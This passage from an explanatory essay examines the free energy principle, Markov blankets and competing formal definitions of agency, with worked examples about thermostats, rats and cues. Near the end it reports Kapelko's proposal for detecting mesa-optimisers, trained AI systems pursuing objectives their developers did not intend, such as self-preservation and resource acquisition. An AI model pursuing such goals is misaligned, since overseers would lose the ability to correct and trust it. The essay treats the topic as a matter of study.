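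Da Costa reports a conjecture that, in systems with enough variables and sufficiently nonlinear dynamics, a blanket over paths implies a blanket over states. Researchers have only partly demonstrated this so far. If it is true, problems found in small examples may not apply to brains and cells.

The restatement also uses paths to answer the question about window-dressing. Engineers use *Bayesian filters* to track a changing quantity, such as the position of an aircraft, from a stream of noisy signals. The restatement argues that the most likely path of a system's internal and active states is also the path of such a filter. This is a closer link to inference than a shared formula, because filters are methods that people use to estimate things.

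The link depends on treating the noise as smooth, and unless the flow is linear, the calculation is accurate only over short periods. The version based on steady states also requires the internal states and the active states each to outnumber the sensory states. Taken literally, this excludes the thermometer, which has one of each. In both versions, the result concerns the most likely path, and noise can push a real system away from it.

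### Is a Markov blanket a real boundary?

Statisticians used Markov blankets long before anyone applied them to organisms. In a network of medical variables, the blanket of an infection consists of its direct causes, such as exposure to a virus, its direct effects, such as a high temperature, and the other causes of those effects. A doctor who knows all of these can ignore the rest of the network when estimating whether the patient is infected. The blanket here is a set of informative variables, not a physical boundary like a skin.

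Papers on the free energy principle often give blankets a more physical role. *Answering Schrödinger's question* suggests thinking of a blanket as the surface of a cell, the state of our sense organs or carefully chosen nodes of the World Wide Web around a province. *The Markov blankets of life* describes a blanket as a statistical boundary between a thing and everything else. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues criticised this move from a statistical device to a real boundary.

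They have good reasons for concern. The second system that Biehl and colleagues constructed has a perfect statistical blanket, although its inside and outside affect each other directly. Physical boundaries can also fail to be blankets. Millidge notes that X-rays and gravity act on neurons without first passing through the senses. Whether a set of variables forms a blanket also depends on which other variables the modeller includes, so a model that leaves out X-rays may contain a blanket even though X-rays still reach the brain.

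Defining blankets over paths answers part of this objection. In the restatement, the paths inside and outside are independent in this way if and only if neither side directly affects the other. Such a blanket therefore reflects what physically influences what, and it could not exist in Biehl and colleagues' second system.

But finding a blanket still doesn't show that the modeller has found a natural boundary. If we divide a metal rod into short segments that exchange heat only with their neighbours, any stretch of the rod has a blanket made up of the segments at its two ends, and we can move the ends wherever we like. Friston and colleagues could accept this, since their restatement treats the lack of direct influence as necessary and sufficient for something to exist as a distinct thing. A biologist who wants to know why a cell ends at its membrane needs a further reason to prefer that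 boundary to the others. Researchers are also trying to detect blankets from the behaviour of systems instead of drawing them by hand, as in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025).

### What would follow if the argument were sound?

Whether every system that persists must minimise free energy depends on what "persist" means. A system with a steady state and the right kind of blanket can be described as minimising it. An animal persists in the everyday sense, but it grows, ages and dies, so it is not in a true steady state. Millidge adds that the steady state must also include the animal's environment. The conditions may be approximately met over short periods, but Millidge says it is still unclear how well the conclusions hold in that case. The version based on paths needs fewer conditions, which makes it the more plausible account of living things.

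Friston and colleagues compare the free energy principle to the principle of least action in physics, from which one can derive the path of a thrown ball. They say that evidence could not refute either principle, but it could refute a model of a particular animal with a specified generative model. Millidge thinks this comparison is too generous, because physicists who apply the principle of least action also make the empirical claim that real systems fit it. He prefers a comparison with Noether's theorem, which connects symmetries to conserved quantities such as energy. The theorem is true whatever the world is like, but it is useful only for systems that have the symmetries. Likewise, nobody can refute the free energy principle as mathematics, but it could fail to apply to brains.

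If the argument is sound and brains meet its conditions, it gives neuroscientists a way to describe brains. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?*, a 2025 paper on consciousness, presents the principle this way, as an explanation of why any physical thing looks as if it infers its environment. Such a description doesn't show that the thing calculates free energy or contains a separate model of the world. In the derivation, the generative model is the system's own long-run probability density. A thermometer has such a density, but no part of it stores probabilities.

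Friston, Da Costa and Parr see the principle's main value as a way to design systems. To build a thermometer, they say, we would start with a generative model and let the device reduce its free energy. People built good thermometers for centuries without this method, but it may be more useful for robots. Biehl and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't depend on the derivation.

The argument is even further from showing that organisms plan by expected free energy. Da Costa's derivation of that quantity applies only when random fluctuations in an organism's own motion are negligible, and it describes only the path the organism is most likely to take. An organism could follow that path without comparing plans, just as a ball follows a path of least action without considering others.

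## Does minimising free energy pick out agents?

Even if the free energy principle holds for everything that stays distinct from its surroundings, it may not be enough to identify which of those things are agents. A cat, a thermostat and a candle flame all keep some quantity close to its usual value, but most people would call only the cat an agent. To justify this, they need a property that the cat has and the other two lack.

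On a broad reading of the principle, minimising free energy does not distinguish agents from other systems. *How Stress Can Change Our Deepest Preferences*, a paper on how people get used to stress, applies the principle to all self-organising systems, from a thermostat or a virus to a civilisation. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, object that pendulums, power grids and candles may have probabilistic steady-state descriptions just as organisms do. For example, a pendulum in a draughty room hangs close to the vertical most of the time, so a large angle has a high surprisal, and gravity and friction bring the pendulum back to less surprising angles. We could say that the pendulum expects to hang straight down and acts to make this true. But if 3 systems in 100 are agents and all 100 minimise free energy, a system that minimises free energy still has only a 3% chance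 of being an agent.

A defender of the free energy principle can reserve agency for systems that minimise free energy in a special way, such as by modelling their own actions. This excludes a pendulum. But the extra condition then separates agents from other things, and it might do so just as well without free energy.

### The conditions that proponents add

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) calls anything with a Markov blanket a "particle" and sorts particles into kinds. An *active* particle has active states, through which its inside can affect its surroundings, and an *inert* one has none. Nobody outside an inert particle could find out whether it minimises free energy, so the paper limits any claims about minds to active particles. A *conservative* particle is an active one whose own motion is almost free of randomness. Its most likely behaviour looks like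 a search for information and preferred sensations. However, the paper notes that because random fluctuations average out in large objects, one could regard all of them as conservative. The category would then include the weights of a pendulum clock as well as the person who winds it.

A *strange* particle meets a stricter condition. Its active states do not directly affect its internal states, so it has to infer its own actions from their effects on its senses. Different sensory histories must also lead to different internal histories, so that the internal states can encode a belief about both the surroundings and the particle's actions. A mercury thermometer is not a strange particle, because its active state, the volume of the mercury, directly sets the height of the column.

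An electronic thermostat seems to meet the condition. Its heater warms the room, the room warms the sensor, and the controller stores the sensor's readings. A rising temperature indicates that the heater is on, so we can interpret the stored readings as a belief about what the thermostat is doing. If an engineer adds a wire that carries a signal of the heater's state directly to the controller, the thermostat has better information about its own action but no longer counts as strange, unless we classify the wire as one of its senses. The condition therefore depends on how we divide up the system, and it can exclude a machine because its information about its own action is too direct.

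In *What is value*, Friston and colleagues ask instead whether a model represents the agent's actions. Their "agency free" agent only follows a policy written into its priors. Their "agency based" agent has *control states*, which represent possible actions, and it infers which would lead to its goal. Control states need not correspond to actions the agent can really take. In the mountain-car simulation, the agent was sometimes unsure which control state was in force, but it always performed the action it considered most probable.

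A car without agency could follow the same route up the hill with no model of its own actions. Telling the two cars apart would require looking inside them. That requirement is sensible, and engineers can meet it by reading the program, but it fits awkwardly with the physical theory. According to *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, internal dynamics in that theory are unmeasurable by construction, and one can say only that they look like inference.

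Models can also differ in how far ahead they predict, which the same paper deliberately leaves open. A particle whose model covers a short time responds by reflex, like a bacterium following a chemical gradient, while one whose model covers a longer time can prepare for events and explore. Agency would then be a matter of degree, which is plausible, since a cat plans further ahead than a bacterium but less far than a person.

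*Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) adds a further level, on the grounds that a strange particle can infer its actions but needs beliefs about its own beliefs to infer that it is causing them. The paper measures the sense of agency by the mutual information between lower-level internal states and actions, as the higher level represents them. If someone thinks that they intend to raise their arm half the time, and that the arm does what they intend 90% of the time, the measure is 0.368 nats. It would be 0.693 nats if they thought the arm always did what they intended, and zero if they saw no connection. Because the measure depends on what the person believes, it would also be high for someone who wrongly thought that they controlled traffic lights. *The anatomy of choice* (Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2013) similarly associates the sense of agency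 with prior beliefs about action.

Each condition excludes something, but each also lets in something that may not belong:

| Condition | Example it excludes | Example it seems to admit |
|---|---|---|
| Steady state with a blanket | An explosion | A pendulum |
| Active states | A sealed box that nothing inside can affect | A thermometer |
| Inference about its own actions | A thermometer | An electronic thermostat |
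| A model of future actions | A thermostat | A chess computer |
| Beliefs about its own beliefs | A chess computer | A program that monitors its own confidence |

Some people will call a chess computer an agent. The more serious problem for the free energy principle is that a reward maximiser can also satisfy the last two conditions. For example, a belief-state planner predicts its own actions and future beliefs without calculating expected free energy. If it counts as an agent, that is because it has a model of its actions and uses the model to plan.

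### Optimal under some prior

The *complete class theorem*, a result from statistics, appears to guarantee that we can treat any sensible behaviour as optimal for some set of beliefs. If so, we can interpret anything that behaves sensibly as a Bayesian agent. Wald (1947) gave the original form of the theorem in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*.

*Statistical Decision Theory* (Rougier, 2017) states the theorem exactly for a finite set of possible states of the world. We first specify how probable each observation is in each state, which actions are available, and the loss from each action in each state. The *risk* of a decision rule in a given state is its expected loss there. One rule *dominates* another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it. The theorem says that a rule is admissible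 if and only if it minimises expected loss for some prior that gives every state a positive probability.

Suppose a rat has to find food on the left or right, and a cue is correct 80% of the time. Missing the food has a loss of 1, and finding it has a loss of 0.

| Rule | Risk if the food is on the left | Risk if it is on the right | Prior probability of "left" that makes the rule optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
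| Follow the cue | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Always go left | 0 | 1 | 0.8 or more |
| Always go right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 or less |
| Do the opposite of the cue | 0.8 | 0.8 | None |

Always going left is optimal for a rat that starts out 90% sure that the food is on the left. Doing the opposite of the cue is never optimal, because following the cue dominates it. So the theorem does not make every behaviour rational. To make doing the opposite optimal, we have to change something that the theorem holds fixed. We could suppose that the rat thinks the cue is wrong 80% of the time, or that it wants to avoid the food. We could also suppose that it has no preferences, since every rule is optimal when every loss is zero.

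Writers on active inference don't always mention the admissibility condition. *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* takes the theorem to suggest that any behaviour, including harmful behaviour, is "Bayes optimal" under some prior belief. A therapist may still do well to ask what someone would have to believe for their behaviour to make sense, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a belief exists. People and animals can behave inadmissibly in ordinary ways. For example, Rougier points out that statisticians in large areas of applied work still use the maximum likelihood estimator most often, although another rule sometimes dominates it.

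*Canonical neural networks perform active inference* keeps the condition and uses the theorem to argue that every network in a certain class implicitly performs active inference. The theorem establishes that a suitable prior exists mathematically, but not that the network contains or uses it. Showing that it does would require separate evidence about how the network's internal states change as it learns.

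### Three explanations of the same choices

In *What is value*, Friston and colleagues acknowledge that different combinations of priors and losses can produce the same decisions. They propose moving the losses into the agent's priors, which leaves only priors, but someone who sees only the agent's choices still has to work out what it believes.

Suppose an animal goes left 73% of the time and right the rest of the time. If it chooses by a softmax, the logarithm of the odds of going left must be 1. At least three active-inference agents would do this. One prefers the left side by 1 nat and has a precision of 1. Another prefers it by only 0.5 nats but has a precision of 2. A third likes both sides equally and has a precision of 1, but thinks that a reward worth 2 nats is on the left with probability 0.75. The expected difference in value is then 2 × (0.75 - 0.25), which is again 1. (Going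 to either side reveals where the reward is, so the information gain cancels.)

One of these agents has a strong preference, one has a weak preference but chooses firmly, and one has no preference between the sides but an uneven belief about where the reward is. Watching the same choice, however many times, will not distinguish them, but new choices might. An experimenter could make the right side also reveal the result of a coin toss, which is worth 0.693 nats of information, or show the animal that the reward is equally likely to be on either side.

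| Agent | Original choice of left | With a coin result on the right | With the reward equally likely on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers left by 1 nat, precision 1 | 0.731 | 0.576 | 0.731 |
| Prefers left by 0.5 nats, precision 2 | 0.731 | 0.405 | 0.731 |
| Likes both sides equally, believes the reward is probably on the left | 0.731 | 0.576 | 0.5 |

Together, the two tests distinguish all three agents. They would not distinguish the first agent from one that has no preference but goes left 73% of the time out of habit, because both would give the same results in every column. To tell those two apart, the experimenter would need another test, such as changing what the animal finds on the left and seeing how soon its behaviour changes.

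Defenders of the principle can welcome this example because they expect evidence to refute particular models, not the principle itself, and these models make different predictions. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston discusses such models alongside the joke about a physicist who offers a dairy farmer a solution for spherical cows in a vacuum. He notes that the founding papers are full of phrases like "as if" and "appears to".

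The reply is a good defence of the research. But if the animal ignored the coin and kept going left 73% of the time, all three models would be wrong. The researcher could propose that the animal's model doesn't include the coin, or that the animal already knows how the coin landed, without changing the principle. If the animal instead went left 58% of the time, the result would support a model with an information bonus, but a reinforcement-learning agent with the same bonus would also go left 58% of the time.

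If we already treat an animal as having beliefs and preferences, we can use the tests to infer what they are. But the results can't show that the free energy principle justifies treating it that way, because any result would have been consistent with the principle. A description that fits every system may be useful for building models, but we can't use it to distinguish agents from other systems.

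### Whether the description helps

Much of the criticism outside academic journals is about whether the free energy principle is useful. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Steven Byrnes (2023) accepts that the principle is a tautology but questions its value. Noether's theorem is also a tautology, but it is useful because a physicist who tries to prove without it that a spinning molecule keeps its angular momentum will end up repeating most of the theorem's proof. Byrnes has yet to find a claim about how the brain works that is easier to explain with the free energy principle than without it.

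Byrnes uses a quiz about thermostats to show the drawback of the vocabulary. Two thermostats control one heater, and the reader has to work out what happens if the heater runs only when both call for heat, and what happens if it runs when either does. Suppose the set-points are 18 and 20 degrees. Someone who thinks about feedback sees at once that the room will stay near 18 degrees in the first case and near 20 in the second. In the language of active inference, each thermostat predicts its own set-point and acts to make the prediction come true. But only one of the predictions comes true, and we still have to think about the wiring to find out which.

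Byrnes bets that even specialists in active inference would answer in the ordinary way. They probably would, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a description that is clumsy for thermostats can still be convenient for a system that has to weigh uncertain signals. The argument that the principle can't be a good starting point for understanding the human brain because it also covers bacteria has a similar weakness. Natural selection applies to both, and biologists find it indispensable, although it doesn't explain human curiosity without much more detail.

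Byrnes makes a stronger point about the word "prediction". A weather-forecasting computer produces a signal now that its designers have optimised to match a later one. A thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature only in the sense that it keeps the temperature constant. Byrnes argues that using one word for both hides what is special about the human cortex, which can store a complicated model and consult it to plan. Proponents draw a similar distinction between shallow and deep models. Both sides therefore agree about what sets a planner apart from a thermostat, but they disagree about whether a principle that covers both helps people see the difference.

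Byrnes also argues that correcting predictions to fit the world requires a different learning algorithm from acting to make the world fit predictions. When a prediction fails, the agent can see what it should have predicted, but when an action fails, it can't see which other action would have worked. An agent with a good model can calculate what its other actions would have led to, as active-inference planners do. But it then has to search through plans, which correcting a prediction doesn't require, so the two tasks remain different even when one formula covers both.

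*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* rejects these arguments as invalid or weak. Yet it calls active inference "already doomed as a general theory of agency", because the theory isn't equipped to handle how inference and decisions depend on context. The reply compares active inference with Newtonian mechanics, which is still useful although it isn't the final theory.

Philosophers who favour *mechanistic* explanation raise a related complaint about biology. They argue that explaining how an animal does something requires identifying the parts involved, what each part does and how they work together. The free energy principle deliberately leaves out these details. Its defenders answer that it leads to more specific proposals, such as predictive coding, in which some groups of neurons send predictions and others return the errors. Experiments can test those proposals, but the explanation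 then comes from the neurons and their connections, and a neuroscientist could accept it without accepting that everything that persists minimises free energy.

### What living things do that flames do not

The *enactive* approach in cognitive science starts from the fact that living things produce themselves, which enactivists call *autopoiesis*. In a cell, for example, enzymes help build the membrane that keeps them together. Because the cell's organisation is precarious and would cease to exist if these processes stopped, some events are good or bad for the cell itself, whatever an observer thinks of them.

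Some proponents of the free energy principle say that a Markov blanket expresses the idea of autopoiesis in statistical terms. Enactivists disagree, and their argument is stronger. A blanket specifies which variables carry information about each other, whereas autopoiesis is about how processes produce one another. For example, a short stretch of a heated metal rod has a blanket at its two ends, but it doesn't build or repair anything.

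Enactivists and *organicists*, who hold that biology must explain organisms as wholes, also object to defining an organism by a fixed set of usual states. Organisms develop, and their descendants come to live in new ways. Critics ask whether the first amphibian to leave the water should have returned to it at once, since land was an unusual place for it to be. A defender can include land among the states available to the lineage, or use the version of the principle that applies to paths and needs no steady state. Either reply avoids the contradiction, but if a theorist adds the new states only after the animal has reached them, the set of usual states no longer explains why it went there.

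López-Díaz and Gershenson try to turn such ideas into a general theory with four conditions that researchers can test separately:

- *Autonomy* means that a system regenerates the structures that keep it going while it exchanges matter with its surroundings.
- *Goal-directedness* means that its activity tends to keep it viable.
- *Agency* requires it to anticipate, using its own organisation, and to adjust its dealings with the environment accordingly.
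- *Open-endedness* means that it can change what it is able to sense and do, and even what counts as success.

López-Díaz and Gershenson note that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all be stable, but the standards that govern their stability have different origins. A person chooses the thermostat's set-point, while the cell's needs come from its own organisation. A cell that repairs its membrane would be autonomous, and one that also made a digestive enzyme before the food arrived would be a candidate for agency. López-Díaz and Gershenson keep Markov blankets and active inference as modelling tools to apply after identifying the right kind of organisation, whereas the free energy principle starts with the blanket. Their measures are provisional, so it is unclear whether different laboratories would classify the same borderline system the same way.

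Accounts based on self-production are better suited to judging whether something is alive than to predicting how it will behave. A warehouse robot that plans its routes would fail the enactive test if it can't build or repair itself. But its planning matters more than self-production for predicting whether it will look for another way round a blocked aisle.

### Definitions for artificial systems

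In *Is the ‘Agent’ Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) doubt that artificial intelligence needs the concept of an agent, and they use active inference as a case study. Both work at the Active Inference Institute, so the criticism comes from within the field. They point out that broad formal definitions of an agent can include thermostats and even soap bubbles. They also argue that words such as "belief", "preference" and "curiosity" add nothing to the mathematics and encourage people to mistake a model for the thing it describes, known as the map-territory fallacy. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) had already rejected this accusation against the free energy principle in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*.

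The warning about vocabulary is fair, because much of the debate depends on technical words that also have everyday meanings. But it doesn't show that the concept of an agent is useless. Whether a machine compares possible actions by their predicted results is a fact about its program, and it matters to anyone who has to predict what the machine will do, whether or not they call it an agent.

Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, wants a definition that would help to detect *mesa-optimisers*, trained systems that pursue objectives of their own, which may differ from those their developers intended. Kapelko defines agency by a loss function with three terms:

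A = α × curiosity + β × empowerment + γ × other objectives

Curiosity depends on prediction errors, and empowerment depends on how much the system's actions influence its later observations. Kapelko proposes measuring how agent-like a system is by comparing the rewards that would explain its behaviour with those of an ideal agent.

The main support for the definition is a table that assigns six goals useful for many purposes, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, to curiosity, empowerment or both. Kapelko made these assignments by judgement and concedes that the definition has "rather weak formal grounds". The formula also requires a negative β, because an agent is supposed to minimise A but seek empowerment, and Kapelko doesn't state this. Kapelko also argues that agency is likely to emerge in large models because networks can approximate smooth functions like A efficiently.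 But the same is true of countless other smooth functions, so this doesn't show that training would lead to A.

### Agency as a consistent interpretation

Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and Simon McGregor take a different formal approach, asking when we can consistently interpret a system's physical states as beliefs. An interpretation consists of a model of some hidden part of the world and a probability distribution for each physical state. It is consistent if, as signals arrive, the system's states change so that the beliefs assigned to them update by Bayes' rule. To interpret the system as solving a decision problem, we also assign it a reward function, and its actions must be optimal given those beliefs.

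For example, a device might add 1 to a counter whenever a cue points left and subtract 1 whenever it points right. Suppose the food stays in one place and each cue is correct 80% of the time. We can then interpret a count of 0 as a probability of 0.5 that the food is on the left, 1 as 0.8, 2 as 0.941 and 3 as 0.985. With each cue, this probability changes as Bayes' rule requires. If the device goes left when the count is positive and right when it is negative, we can interpret it as looking for food.

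Suppose that the counter can't go above 3. When it is at 3, another cue to the left should raise the probability to 0.996, but the count stays the same, so the interpretation fails. We would have to find another model of the world that fits the device, such as one in which the food sometimes moves, and check it against every state and signal. An interpretation therefore constrains how the system works inside, which a prior chosen to fit a few observed decisions doesn't.

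The interpretation-based approach also allows agents to be wrong. In the physical argument for the free energy principle, a system's encoded belief is correct by definition. Here, the device's beliefs have to be consistent with the model we assign to it, but that model can be false. If someone replaced the cue with a random one, the device would keep updating as before, and we could say it was mistaken about the cue. The approach also doesn't require a steady state or a Markov blanket.

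It still doesn't sort the world into agents and everything else. A stone that never changes has only one state, and we can consistently interpret it as having a fixed belief and facing a decision problem in which staying put is always best. A system can also have several consistent interpretations, with different beliefs and goals, so on this view an agent is a system together with an interpretation of it. To exclude the stone, we have to add a requirement, for instance that the interpretation give a much shorter prediction of the system's behaviour than a physical description does. The counter would pass this test if it had thousands of complicated parts, but the stone would fail because the physical prediction "it stays where it is" is already as short as a prediction can be.
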